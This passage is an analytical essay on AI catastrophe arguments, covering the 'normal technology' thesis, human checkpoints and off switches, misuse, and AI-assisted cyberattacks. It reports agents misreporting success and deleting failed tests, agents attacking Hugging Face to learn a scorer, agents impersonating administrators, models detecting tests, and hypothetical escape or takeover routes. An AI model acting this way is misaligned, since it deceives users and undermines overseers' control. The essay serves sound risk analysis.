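Similar conduct occurs outside laboratories. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of misreported success in around 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, though it had deleted one it failed to convert. The most serious case so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July, which some 700 agents joined. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn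 how an automated scorer worked. They did not need an urge to dominate to attack a real company.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that calling such incidents "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures what matters. That is a fair complaint about the headlines, but the incidents are no less real. Moody describes agents that impersonated a website's administrator and invented human identities to deceive people.

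Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that small-scale cheating indicates worse trouble "in settings where the stakes are higher". InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August that gives this view some support, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. But such misconduct is still very far from causing mass death. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported, and rates 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post when something goes badly wrong than when work goes normally.

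No one can turn a cheating rate into a probability of catastrophe, either. A company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a thousand tasks a day, each as tempting as Gray Swan's, should expect it to cheat on about eight of them. To estimate the chance of catastrophe from that, one would also need to know how often a single cheat could do enormous damage, and whether the system would persist once people resisted. None of these studies measured those things, and none found a system trying to gain lasting power over people, but they do show that unintended conduct is common enough to plan for.

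### The chances to refuse

Pinker imagines a computer that is malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof, and his advice is "Don't build one."

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a superintelligence would want to preserve us because AI systems depend on people, a dependence RAND also found. They compare this to our need for the plants that produce our oxygen, though people still clear forests despite that need. To manage without us, a superintelligence would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Building such an economy would take a long time, and people could stop at each major step. They could also refuse to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction or more data centres.

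These steps also serve as warnings. Because most of them are still far off, Richards and colleagues think extinction by a rogue AI should not be a global priority yet, and that making it one would distract from present harms. They recognize that an AI might persuade people to take the steps for it. They propose teaching people to resist manipulation and building tools against it, as companies already do against fraudulent emails. Fewer people would then be manipulated, but an AI might need only a few helpers.

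In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, was asked about an AI that was wiping out humanity. He replied, "don't you think humans would then go about turning these computers off?" By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though Swoboda and colleagues note that he worried more about malicious use than superintelligence. He could therefore have changed his mind about the danger while still believing that people would turn off an AI that was wiping out humanity, since being able to do so does nothing to prevent misuse.

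Swoboda and colleagues put the whole argument into premises, which run roughly as follows.

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
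3. At any checkpoint, people have the opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

The conclusion is that people *can* prevent the threat, which is weaker than saying that they will. Several checkpoints help most when the decisions are independent. If people had a 50% chance of refusing at each of five checkpoints, the chance that they would never refuse would be about 3%. But the same cause could make them give way every time. If there were a 50% chance that rivalry was too fierce for anyone ever to refuse, and otherwise the decisions were independent as before, the chance that they would never refuse would be about 52%.

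Swoboda and colleagues test the premises by separating decisions made before a superintelligence exists from those made after. They have little faith in the later ones, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It might make money on financial markets, hack into weapons it had not been given, and keep copies of itself in many places. Power grids and banks could also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would hurt everyone.

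This reasoning depends heavily on the definition, and someone who doubts that intelligence brings power over the physical world will doubt parts of it too. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on an off switch that the system has had time to prepare for. The division into before and after is also less fixed than it looks. Companies could automate ports and mines, or armies could give AI control of weapons, years before anyone built a superintelligence, and people could still refuse to take those early steps.

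The early decisions are opportunities to intervene, but only if people recognize them. New abilities have often surprised developers, and the tools for examining a model's inner workings can give plausible but wrong explanations. Monitoring is difficult, partly because models do not reliably admit to cheating when asked, as the AI Security Institute found. Outsiders may learn of a problem even later than developers do. According to Moody, OpenAI seems to have known for months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German wiki.

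### Whether rivals can refuse

People who recognize a danger may still not stop if stopping means losing to a competitor who continues. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading company did. They argue that if companies would not pause when profits were still small, there is little reason to expect them to do so when the stakes are highest.

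The letter is imperfect evidence because it called on companies to stop over dangers that no existing system had demonstrated, and a frightening accident might have influenced them more. But an accident would have to persuade all of them. If ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is only about 35%. So although a developer that must pass several checkpoints is more likely to stop at one of them, adding competitors makes it less likely that every developer stops.

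Most AI researchers carry on working and do not want governments to control their field as they control nuclear weapons research. Richards and colleagues take this as a sign that those researchers think the risk of extinction is remote. Some surely do, but rivalry also weakens this inference, because a researcher who feared extinction might carry on if they expected rivals to continue regardless.

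Competition can also favour caution. Grace notes that people will hesitate to use systems they cannot trust, even very capable ones, and a public ranking of cheating rates gives buyers a reason to choose the more honest model. But buyers mostly care about harm to themselves. Grace expects the market to produce more goal-directed systems than would be best for society, because some of their side effects fall on other people. In Gray Swan's scenario, for example, one team set the agent to work and another team lost its file.

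Governments face similar pressure. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues report that one of his concerns was that the bill might hold back innovation in a competitive global field. Some uses of AI should be easier to refuse. Richards and colleagues think nearly everyone could agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. A country would give up little by keeping to such an agreement, whereas a company that declines to build its next model starts losing customers as soon as a rival releases one.

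## The view that ordinary institutions can contain the damage

Companies were cutting corners on safety to beat their rivals long before AI. American steamboat operators did it in the nineteenth century, as did meatpackers, mine owners and, later, the first aviation companies. Customers and workers bore much of the cost of accidents, and the practice declined when regulation shifted that cost back to the companies. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the most developed version of the view that Lind and Michael defended in a few sentences in September 2026.

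In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep rising indefinitely, but doubt that this will give AI power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, unless people let it. They would therefore concentrate on limiting what AI systems can reach and do, and they put much less trust in attempts to give a powerful system good values.

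Narayanan and Kapoor present all this as the median outcome and put no probabilities on better or worse ones. Someone can therefore think the essay is right about the most likely course of events and still want to prepare for a catastrophe, because there may be, say, a one in twenty chance that it is wrong.

### Why capability spreads slowly

The argument distinguishes four things that people often group together as "AI progress". *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider process by which a society takes it up, often changing its workplaces, habits and laws. In slides for a World Bank talk of the same name, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software: first language models, then code editors built on them, then individuals making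 simple apps, and finally a world in which people expect software tailored to them. A breakthrough can speed up invention without speeding up diffusion much.

Electricity is their main precedent. Productivity statistics showed little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electrifying until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

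Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been picking up diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan, Kapoor and other colleagues had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Regulators enforce some of this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

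Products also take longer to build when errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, taught itself chess in a few hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but it took over two decades because every round put vehicles on real roads.

Many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

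### Control and competition

Firms also have a commercial reason to keep AI under control, because a system that often does the wrong thing loses them money. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paper clip thought experiment by imagining a robot told to fetch paper clips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They conclude that a system that took its orders so literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

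Narayanan and Kapoor don't think control requires a person to approve every action. A person in that role tends to approve everything without checking, or works so slowly that a less careful competitor wins. Engineers have many other methods. They can audit a system before release, monitor it in use, give it only the access its task requires (a rule known in computer security as *least privilege*), make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit. Stock exchanges tightened their circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it, much as factory workers moved from making things to supervising machines.

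Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of the market rewarding safety is the self-driving car. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused the difference. But the sample is small, and it comes from an industry where crashes are easy to see and to trace to a company, and where a regulator can revoke a licence.

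They acknowledge that social media is a counterexample. Researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms caused, so neither customers nor regulators could punish the companies effectively. Some uses of AI will be more like social media in this respect. Liability also works only if the company survives to pay, and they concede that a big enough AI company could destroy civilization before its bad safety record put it out of business.

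*AI as Normal Technology* compares races between countries over AI with the history of nuclear power. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station harms mainly the country that built it. A government that lets hospitals or banks use unsafe AI likewise harms mostly its own citizens. This is a good reply about accidents, but it does not cover weapons, and the essay explicitly leaves military AI aside. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that this omits the main reason countries race. Armed forces depend on civilian companies for advanced AI, so military rivalry can stop a government from restraining those companies.

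The cheating and the break-in at Hugging Face raise another difficulty. The paper clip example assumes that a system that behaves badly will do so in the early, harmless tests, but some models now recognize tests and adjust their answers. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. In their guide, they also argue that risks arise when companies deploy AI, "not when it is developed". But the attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing, so controls on deployment would have come too late.

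### Where to stop misuse

Developers try to prevent misuse mainly by training models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this always to be brittle, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a dangerous link. An attacker who is targeting a company's staff might use AI to:

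1. scan social media for personal information;
2. pick out employees who have revealed a lot about themselves;
3. write each of them a convincing email;
4. use the passwords they give away to get into their accounts.

A model asked to write an email has no way to distinguish a phishing attack from a marketing campaign, because the plan connecting the steps of an attack exists only in the attacker's own software. The model therefore cannot refuse attackers without also refusing honest marketers.

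Developers could give models more context, for instance by letting them read a user's search history, to help the models judge the user's intentions. But this would breach the principle of least privilege and create a new store of personal data that someone could steal.

The main defences should therefore be *downstream* of the model, at the places where an attack has to succeed. For phishing, these are mail filters, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorized access, and staff training. Other cyberattacks call for finding and patching software flaws, and biological weapons call for controls on dangerous materials and screening of orders for them. Companies and governments built most of these defences to stop attackers who did not have AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen them and also rely on them against an AI that pursued its own goals, a danger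 they consider far more speculative.

The argument about context is convincing for the email, but less so for the whole attack. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of the tasks is inherently malicious, yet logging in to strangers' accounts with stolen passwords is rarely innocent. Some requests, such as one for step-by-step help in making a pathogen deadlier, are dangerous whoever makes them, so a model needs little context to refuse them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals deter casual offenders. That may matter quite a lot for the rarest and worst crimes, if few of the people who want to commit them are also skilled and persistent.

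### The balance between attack and defence

The *balance between attack and defence* is how much a capability helps attackers compared with how much it helps the people they attack. A program that finds flaws in software helps both, because a thief can use a flaw to break in and the owner can repair it. Whether the world becomes safer depends on which of them benefits more, and a demonstration that AI can find flaws does not show that.

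Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to benefit more from AI than attackers, at least in computer security. A system's owner can search it for flaws before releasing it, usually with access to its inner workings that outsiders lack, and a single repair can protect every user. They add that making models useless for finding flaws could backfire, since defenders would lose the help while determined attackers trained their own models.

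Narayanan and Kapoor develop the historical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), which argues for strengthening society's defences over restricting AI companies. One of their examples is *fuzzers*, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have been far better than unaided people at finding certain flaws. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but they became mainly a tool of defence. The transition to the internet was rougher. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the AI transition to be smooth by default either.

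Steve Blank disagrees, arguing in *Anthropic Mythos* that Anthropic's Mythos model has tilted the odds towards attackers. One reason to take this seriously is that defenders still have to repair a flaw after it is found, and the announcement that lets them do so also helps attackers exploit it. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, attackers begin scanning for systems that still have the flaw within minutes of the announcement, "often before security teams have finished reading the advisory".

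The first half of the essay depends on institutions adopting AI slowly, but slow adoption would also delay their use of it for defence. In the May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal gang can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find the money, get approval, train its staff and avoid interrupting care.

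AI could favour defenders overall while leaving some of them badly exposed. As an invented example, suppose attackers can exploit a new capability after one month, a large bank can use it for defence after three, and a hospital needs two years to do the same. The bank is at a disadvantage for two months and the hospital for 23. If another such capability arrives every six months, the hospital never catches up. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects a roughly similar gap, telling R&D World that organizations already building defences with AI will be readier for the next attacking tools "than the ones that are slower to adopt".

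Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as the places at real risk. These include essential services whose collapse would make an attack a catastrophe, so how well defenders do on average is a poor guide to the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such institutions need help with defence, and that this will take planning and investment. Their conclusion is close to the argument for preparation and quite far from Lind's confidence that existing law is adequate.

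Narayanan and Kapoor's guide points out that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, and a reader can accept either without the other. By their account, for example, the journalist Derek Thompson agrees in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI will change the labour market slowly, but worries that it will quickly become dangerous in many other areas.

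### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most careful users of AI, when the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. In July 2025 the social network X released an update of its chatbot Grok that the group says nobody had tested. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it offline, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned.

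Professionals also adopted AI hastily. The AI Futures Project cites studies in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They mostly used chatbots without waiting for a hospital or law firm to buy and approve a system. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its tariffs on other countries, because the odd formula behind them matched what four popular chatbots suggested. The government denied it.

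Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that such statistics count much mundane work, such as transcribing dictated notes. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is so wide that the surveys probably asked about different things. A second opinion can also make care safer, since even an unreliable chatbot may point out something a tired doctor has missed.

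The Grok episode did limited harm, but it is harder to explain away because it contradicts the claim that bad behaviour leads to "immediate shutdown and redesign". The company withdrew the product and released it again within days, and a later Grok model was among the worst for cheating in Gray Swan's test. We can't infer from one careless company what most hospitals will do, but whether a catastrophe happens may depend more on the most careless company than on the typical one.

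The AI Futures Project also thinks that ordinary precautions would fail against a much more capable opponent. A good password protects you from most thieves, but not from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, if it is targeting you. Intelligence agencies therefore don't rely on computer security alone, but also try to make sure their staff are loyal. The equivalent for AI is alignment. If the attacker's and defender's AIs were both misaligned, adding more AI to the defence would not help, because the two systems might strike a deal. This is a serious objection for anyone who expects AI systems with the skill and resources of an intelligence agency. It is a weak objection to using downstream defences against criminals who use today's chatbots.

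The deepest disagreement is about what happens inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself in an accelerating loop between 2027 and 2035. The companies adopt their own models at once, with hardly any regulation to slow them. A capable enough system could then help its owners get past other obstacles, for example by influencing the officials who enforce the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles are outside the AI system, and that a better design doesn't remove the need for drug trials, building permits or a customer willing to hand over control.

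They are less certain of this than their critics sometimes suggest. They concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as the example. Much of the reassurance therefore depends on such a discontinuity not happening, which neither side can rule out.

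### How the predictions have fared

Unlike many contributions to this dispute, the essay made testable predictions, including that AI adoption would remain slow in tasks where errors have serious consequences.

The economy as a whole still looks normal. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor could point to average growth in the United States, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. In November, Vinsel (2026) wrote in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". But jobs and everyday use are indirect evidence about high-stakes tasks.

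The evidence against the prediction comes mainly from places with few outside regulators. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a LessWrong essay, notes that the American armed forces already use AI widely and that the Pentagon asked Anthropic for unrestricted access to its most advanced model "for all lawful purposes". Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded military AI, so this doesn't refute them, but it makes their prediction less useful to anyone worried about catastrophe. The same essay reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has written about 90% of its own code. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor stressed how much hand-written code AI products still needed, which no longer describes the software industry well.

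The prediction looks right for the labour market, plausible for work that a regulator or a cautious institution has to approve, and wrong for software. Software runs hospitals and power grids, so haste in software could have serious consequences.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting political events such as elections. They think that chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and that the best human teams are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project replied that a critic in 1980 could have said the same of professional pundits. Philip Tetlock later identified *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, and researchers then developed better methods for combining many people's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the limit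 moves as polls and training improve. They claim only that forecasting isn't like chess, where enormous amounts of calculation give a machine a decisive advantage.

As of 2026, the prediction that AI would not outperform the best human teams at forecasting still held, though perhaps not for much longer. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but remained about 20% behind superforecasters. At the recent rate of improvement, they would match superforecasters in mid-2027. The LessWrong essay overstates the case when it calls the prediction "already being falsified", because AI would have to surpass the best human teams, not just match them.

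It may also be hard to tell when AI has passed people who work with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. If those people can always use the latest system, they can hardly lose to it. A fairer test would compare people using an AI with the same AI working alone. In chess, a human partner could still help a computer for years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but no longer could by about 2013. If the same thing happened in forecasting, the prediction would in effect have failed.

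They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They stressed "against their own interests" because participants in most persuasion tests have little to lose. In one set of experiments, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others gave up at most a £20 bonus to charity, and people often donate to charity unprompted.

The 2026 evidence leaves this unsettled. The LessWrong essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponent, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. GPT-4 was old even then, so current models may well do better. But the debates tested whether people changed their opinions, and the prediction was about whether they would act against their own interests. The essay also cites suicides that followed long conversations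 with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to an AI companion. These cases are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. They are tragic enough to justify precautions now, but they don't show how large a part the chatbot played, or whether a skilled human manipulator would have had less influence.

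## The reply that human misuse is enough, and what cyberattacks show

A company that uses AI has good reason to keep it under control, because it loses money and customers when the AI makes mistakes, but someone who uses AI to attack a hospital wants to cause damage. People who worry about misuse therefore argue that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without becoming superintelligent or developing motives of its own.

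The argument goes that some people already want to do great harm, but many of them fail or never try because they lack skill, helpers or money. AI systems increasingly do work that used to take skilled people, and do it more cheaply. Unless defences also improve, more people will be able to do serious harm, and those who already can will be able to do more.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) describe how this would happen. They call an AI system *efficient* if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and *scalable* if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. With efficient systems, more people can afford to carry out an attack, and those who already could are able to repeat it far more often if the system is also scalable. Once attacks are cheap and easy to repeat, people who used to be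 too poor or too obscure to target also become worth attacking.

Their main example is *spear phishing*, in which the attacker tailors a phishing message to one victim. It works better than sending the same email to a million people, but somebody has to study the victim and write convincingly. Attackers have had to choose between many poor attempts and a few good ones. Software that does the research and writing largely removes this tradeoff, and the attacker may not even need to speak the victim's language.

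Brundage and colleagues also suggest that people will be more willing to do harm through a machine, because they feel further from their victims and less likely to get caught. As evidence that distance matters, they note that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, often develop post-traumatic stress. We can infer little from this about computer criminals, who rarely see their victims anyway.

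Total harm is roughly the number of attackers, times the attacks each one makes, times the average damage per attack. When attacks get cheaper, the first two numbers rise, but the average damage could fall because many of the new victims are small. If twice as many attackers each made three times as many attacks, and the average damage halved, total harm would triple.

The argument's weakest step is from more crime to catastrophe. Tripling the amount of crime would be very bad, but it would not be a catastrophe. Most criminals want money, and they can't collect it from a country in ruins. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups are trying to achieve, though it is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Some groups do want mass casualties. The Decoder mentions a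 study showing that terrorists have got round the safeguards of commercial chatbots to plan attacks. How much misuse adds to the risk of catastrophe depends on how many people who want mass casualties lack only what AI can supply.

Cyberattacks are a good test of the argument because they need little besides skill, labour and computers, whereas a biological attack also needs materials and laboratory work.

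### Measuring what AI adds

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other tools available to them. If a chatbot explains something the person could have found just as easily with a search engine, the uplift is close to zero, even if the conversation looks alarming.

An AI that beats an unaided expert at finding software flaws may add little for an expert who already uses fuzzers, so comparing AI with unaided people can overstate its effect. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that language models are a real improvement, but they measure that improvement against tools like fuzzers rather than unaided people.

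For attackers able to hire a human expert, AI may also be the more expensive option. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of its ten attempts. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* estimates from AISI's data that each success would cost about $2,900 to $3,500. A human expert could do the same job reliably in 14 hours, for $1,750 to $2,625.

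That comparison was soon out of date. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that by November an OpenAI model could break into a much better defended test network at a median cost of $168. That is less than a tenth of what Bowley's expert would charge for the easier network, although it excludes the wages of anyone operating the model.

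Uplift also depends on who is using the AI. An intelligence agency already employs hackers, while a small gang may not know anyone able and willing to do the work. But novices don't necessarily gain the most, because an expert knows what to ask for and can tell when the answer is wrong. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote that flaws were becoming easier to exploit at scale because of AI's use "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record, a computer security news site.

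### If people are to blame

One objection is that the people who misuse AI are to blame for the misuse, so AI needs no special attention. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a more careful version from remarks in the press and call it the Argument from Human Frailty. They use "frailty" to mean ordinary human limitations, including ignorance, carelessness and malice, in the people who design, use or regulate AI.

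The argument's premise is that AI could threaten human existence only in combination with such failings. If so, people could reduce the threat by correcting the failings, which they have good reason to do anyway. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

This argument is a reason to worry about misuse instead of takeovers. Several of the people whose remarks Swoboda and colleagues draw on think that misuse, for instance by a rogue political leader, is more pressing than a machine that seeks power.

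Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks, but they doubt the rest of the argument. People can work on human failings and takeover scenarios at the same time, and they may need to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Harm could also arise without any obvious failing, for example if several research groups each did something sensible but the combined results were dangerous. If a defender of the argument called that a failing too, because somebody should have been paying attention, then every harm from any technology would count as a human failing, and nobody could use the argument to decide what to do.

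People who make this reply also doubt that humans can overcome their limitations well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. In computer security, Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that most users were still vulnerable to simple attacks despite many years of warnings.

Blaming the attacker also doesn't rule out restricting the tool. Governments hold bombers responsible for bombings and still control who can buy explosives, because explosives are easier to track than everybody who might want to use them. Whether AI is also easier to track than the people who might misuse it is a practical question, separate from who deserves the blame.

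### If criminals would manage anyway

A better objection is that determined attackers don't need AI. Brundage and colleagues themselves describe how, before 2018, Russian hackers sent expertly tailored messages to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department. The NCSC has found that recent AI-assisted attackers exploit old weaknesses with tools that add nothing to what a typical attacker could already do.

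This is convincing for states and the most capable gangs, but less so for the many attacks that have not been worth anyone's time. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of yielding $10,000, or $500 on average. No sensible criminal will attempt it if the work costs $2,000, but if the work costs $168, the attacker can expect a profit of $332 and has a reason to try it on every similar victim. The AI does not have to do anything a person could not for this to happen.

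Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe cares less about profit, so a lower price matters to them mainly if they could not afford the work before. AI may let a small group without experts carry out a plan that it otherwise could not. A hostile state could probably have launched the attack already, and AI does not weaken whatever has been stopping it, such as fear of retaliation.

### What people foresaw in 2018

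The case for preparing depends on people being able to foresee at least some of the harm. The predictions that Brundage and colleagues published in February 2018 are a useful test, because they came long before anyone could have copied them from the news. The 26 authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic. They considered only AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

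At the time, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. Unless someone developed adequate defences first, they expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and more common, make some new ones possible, and make attacks in general more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

In one of their fictional scenarios, large companies and some governments use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. A year or two later, criminals in eastern Europe use the same methods to spread ransomware, which locks people's devices until they pay. The ransomware mostly fails against devices with up-to-date software, but it locks older phones and laptops, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each. The defenders stop the outbreak only with countermeasures that ruin millions more devices and disrupt heating and lighting around the world.

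Part of this scenario proved accurate. The attackers the NCSC described in November 2026 also used tools that other people had built for defence, in this case for authorized security testing, and also succeeded mainly where someone had neglected basic security. But the scenario involves far more money and disruption than anything the NCSC described.

The report was less accurate about timing. Its five-year forecast ran to early 2023, but the best-known campaign run largely by AI came to light in late 2025, and the NCSC dates the start of the marked rise to September 2026. The prediction that attacks would be harder to trace is also doubtful so far. The NCSC finds AI-run attacks "noisy" and easy to detect, although detecting an attack is easier than working out who is behind it.

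Brundage and colleagues deserve little credit for predicting more cyberattacks, since computer crime was growing anyway. Their more specific prediction, that AI would let more attackers use familiar attacks against more victims, has held up well. They foresaw the kind of harm about eight years ahead, but could not say when it would come or how large it would be.

### More attacks

By December 2026 there was good evidence that AI-assisted cyberattacks had become more common, but only weak evidence that AI made each attack more damaging. No known attack had come close to causing a catastrophe.

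In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted an espionage operation in which a group it called GTG-1002 used AI agents. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* says the agents ran the operation largely by themselves, from finding weak points to analysing intelligence, and claims that the campaign "completely changes the dynamics of cyberwarfare". Palo Alto Networks sells defences against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. One campaign shows that attackers can use AI in this way, but not how many do.

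For most of 2026, the expected wave of attacks did not arrive. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers then released fixes at record rates. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. A sceptic could fairly have said that the prediction had failed.

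Two months later the sceptic would have had to reconsider. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that on 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organizations in several sectors had suffered incidents. The attackers used automated hacking tools with cheap open-weight models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. One of these tools was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

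The phrase "marked rise" is vague, but Japan has published figures. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, October's total would have been about 1,600, more than eight times the spring level. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the exact number is unknown. Reports are also an imperfect measure of attacks, because one break-in at a company that stores data for others can lead to many reports.

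On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). Some of the apparent increase may come from officials looking harder for AI, and conspicuous attacks are easier to count than stealthy ones. But agencies in three countries reported much the same thing about the same few months, so better counting probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

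### More damage per attack

Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks the NCSC studied caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network for later use. Hackers achieved both long before they had AI. To find out whether AI makes attacks worse, somebody would have to compare the losses from these attacks with those from similar attacks that did not use it.

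There are plausible reasons to expect either result. AI agents work quickly and search exhaustively, and the NCSC says they can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. That leaves defenders less time to limit the damage. But cheap attacks reach many small victims who have little to lose, and the agents' noisy activity gives an alert defender a chance to step in, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be quieter.

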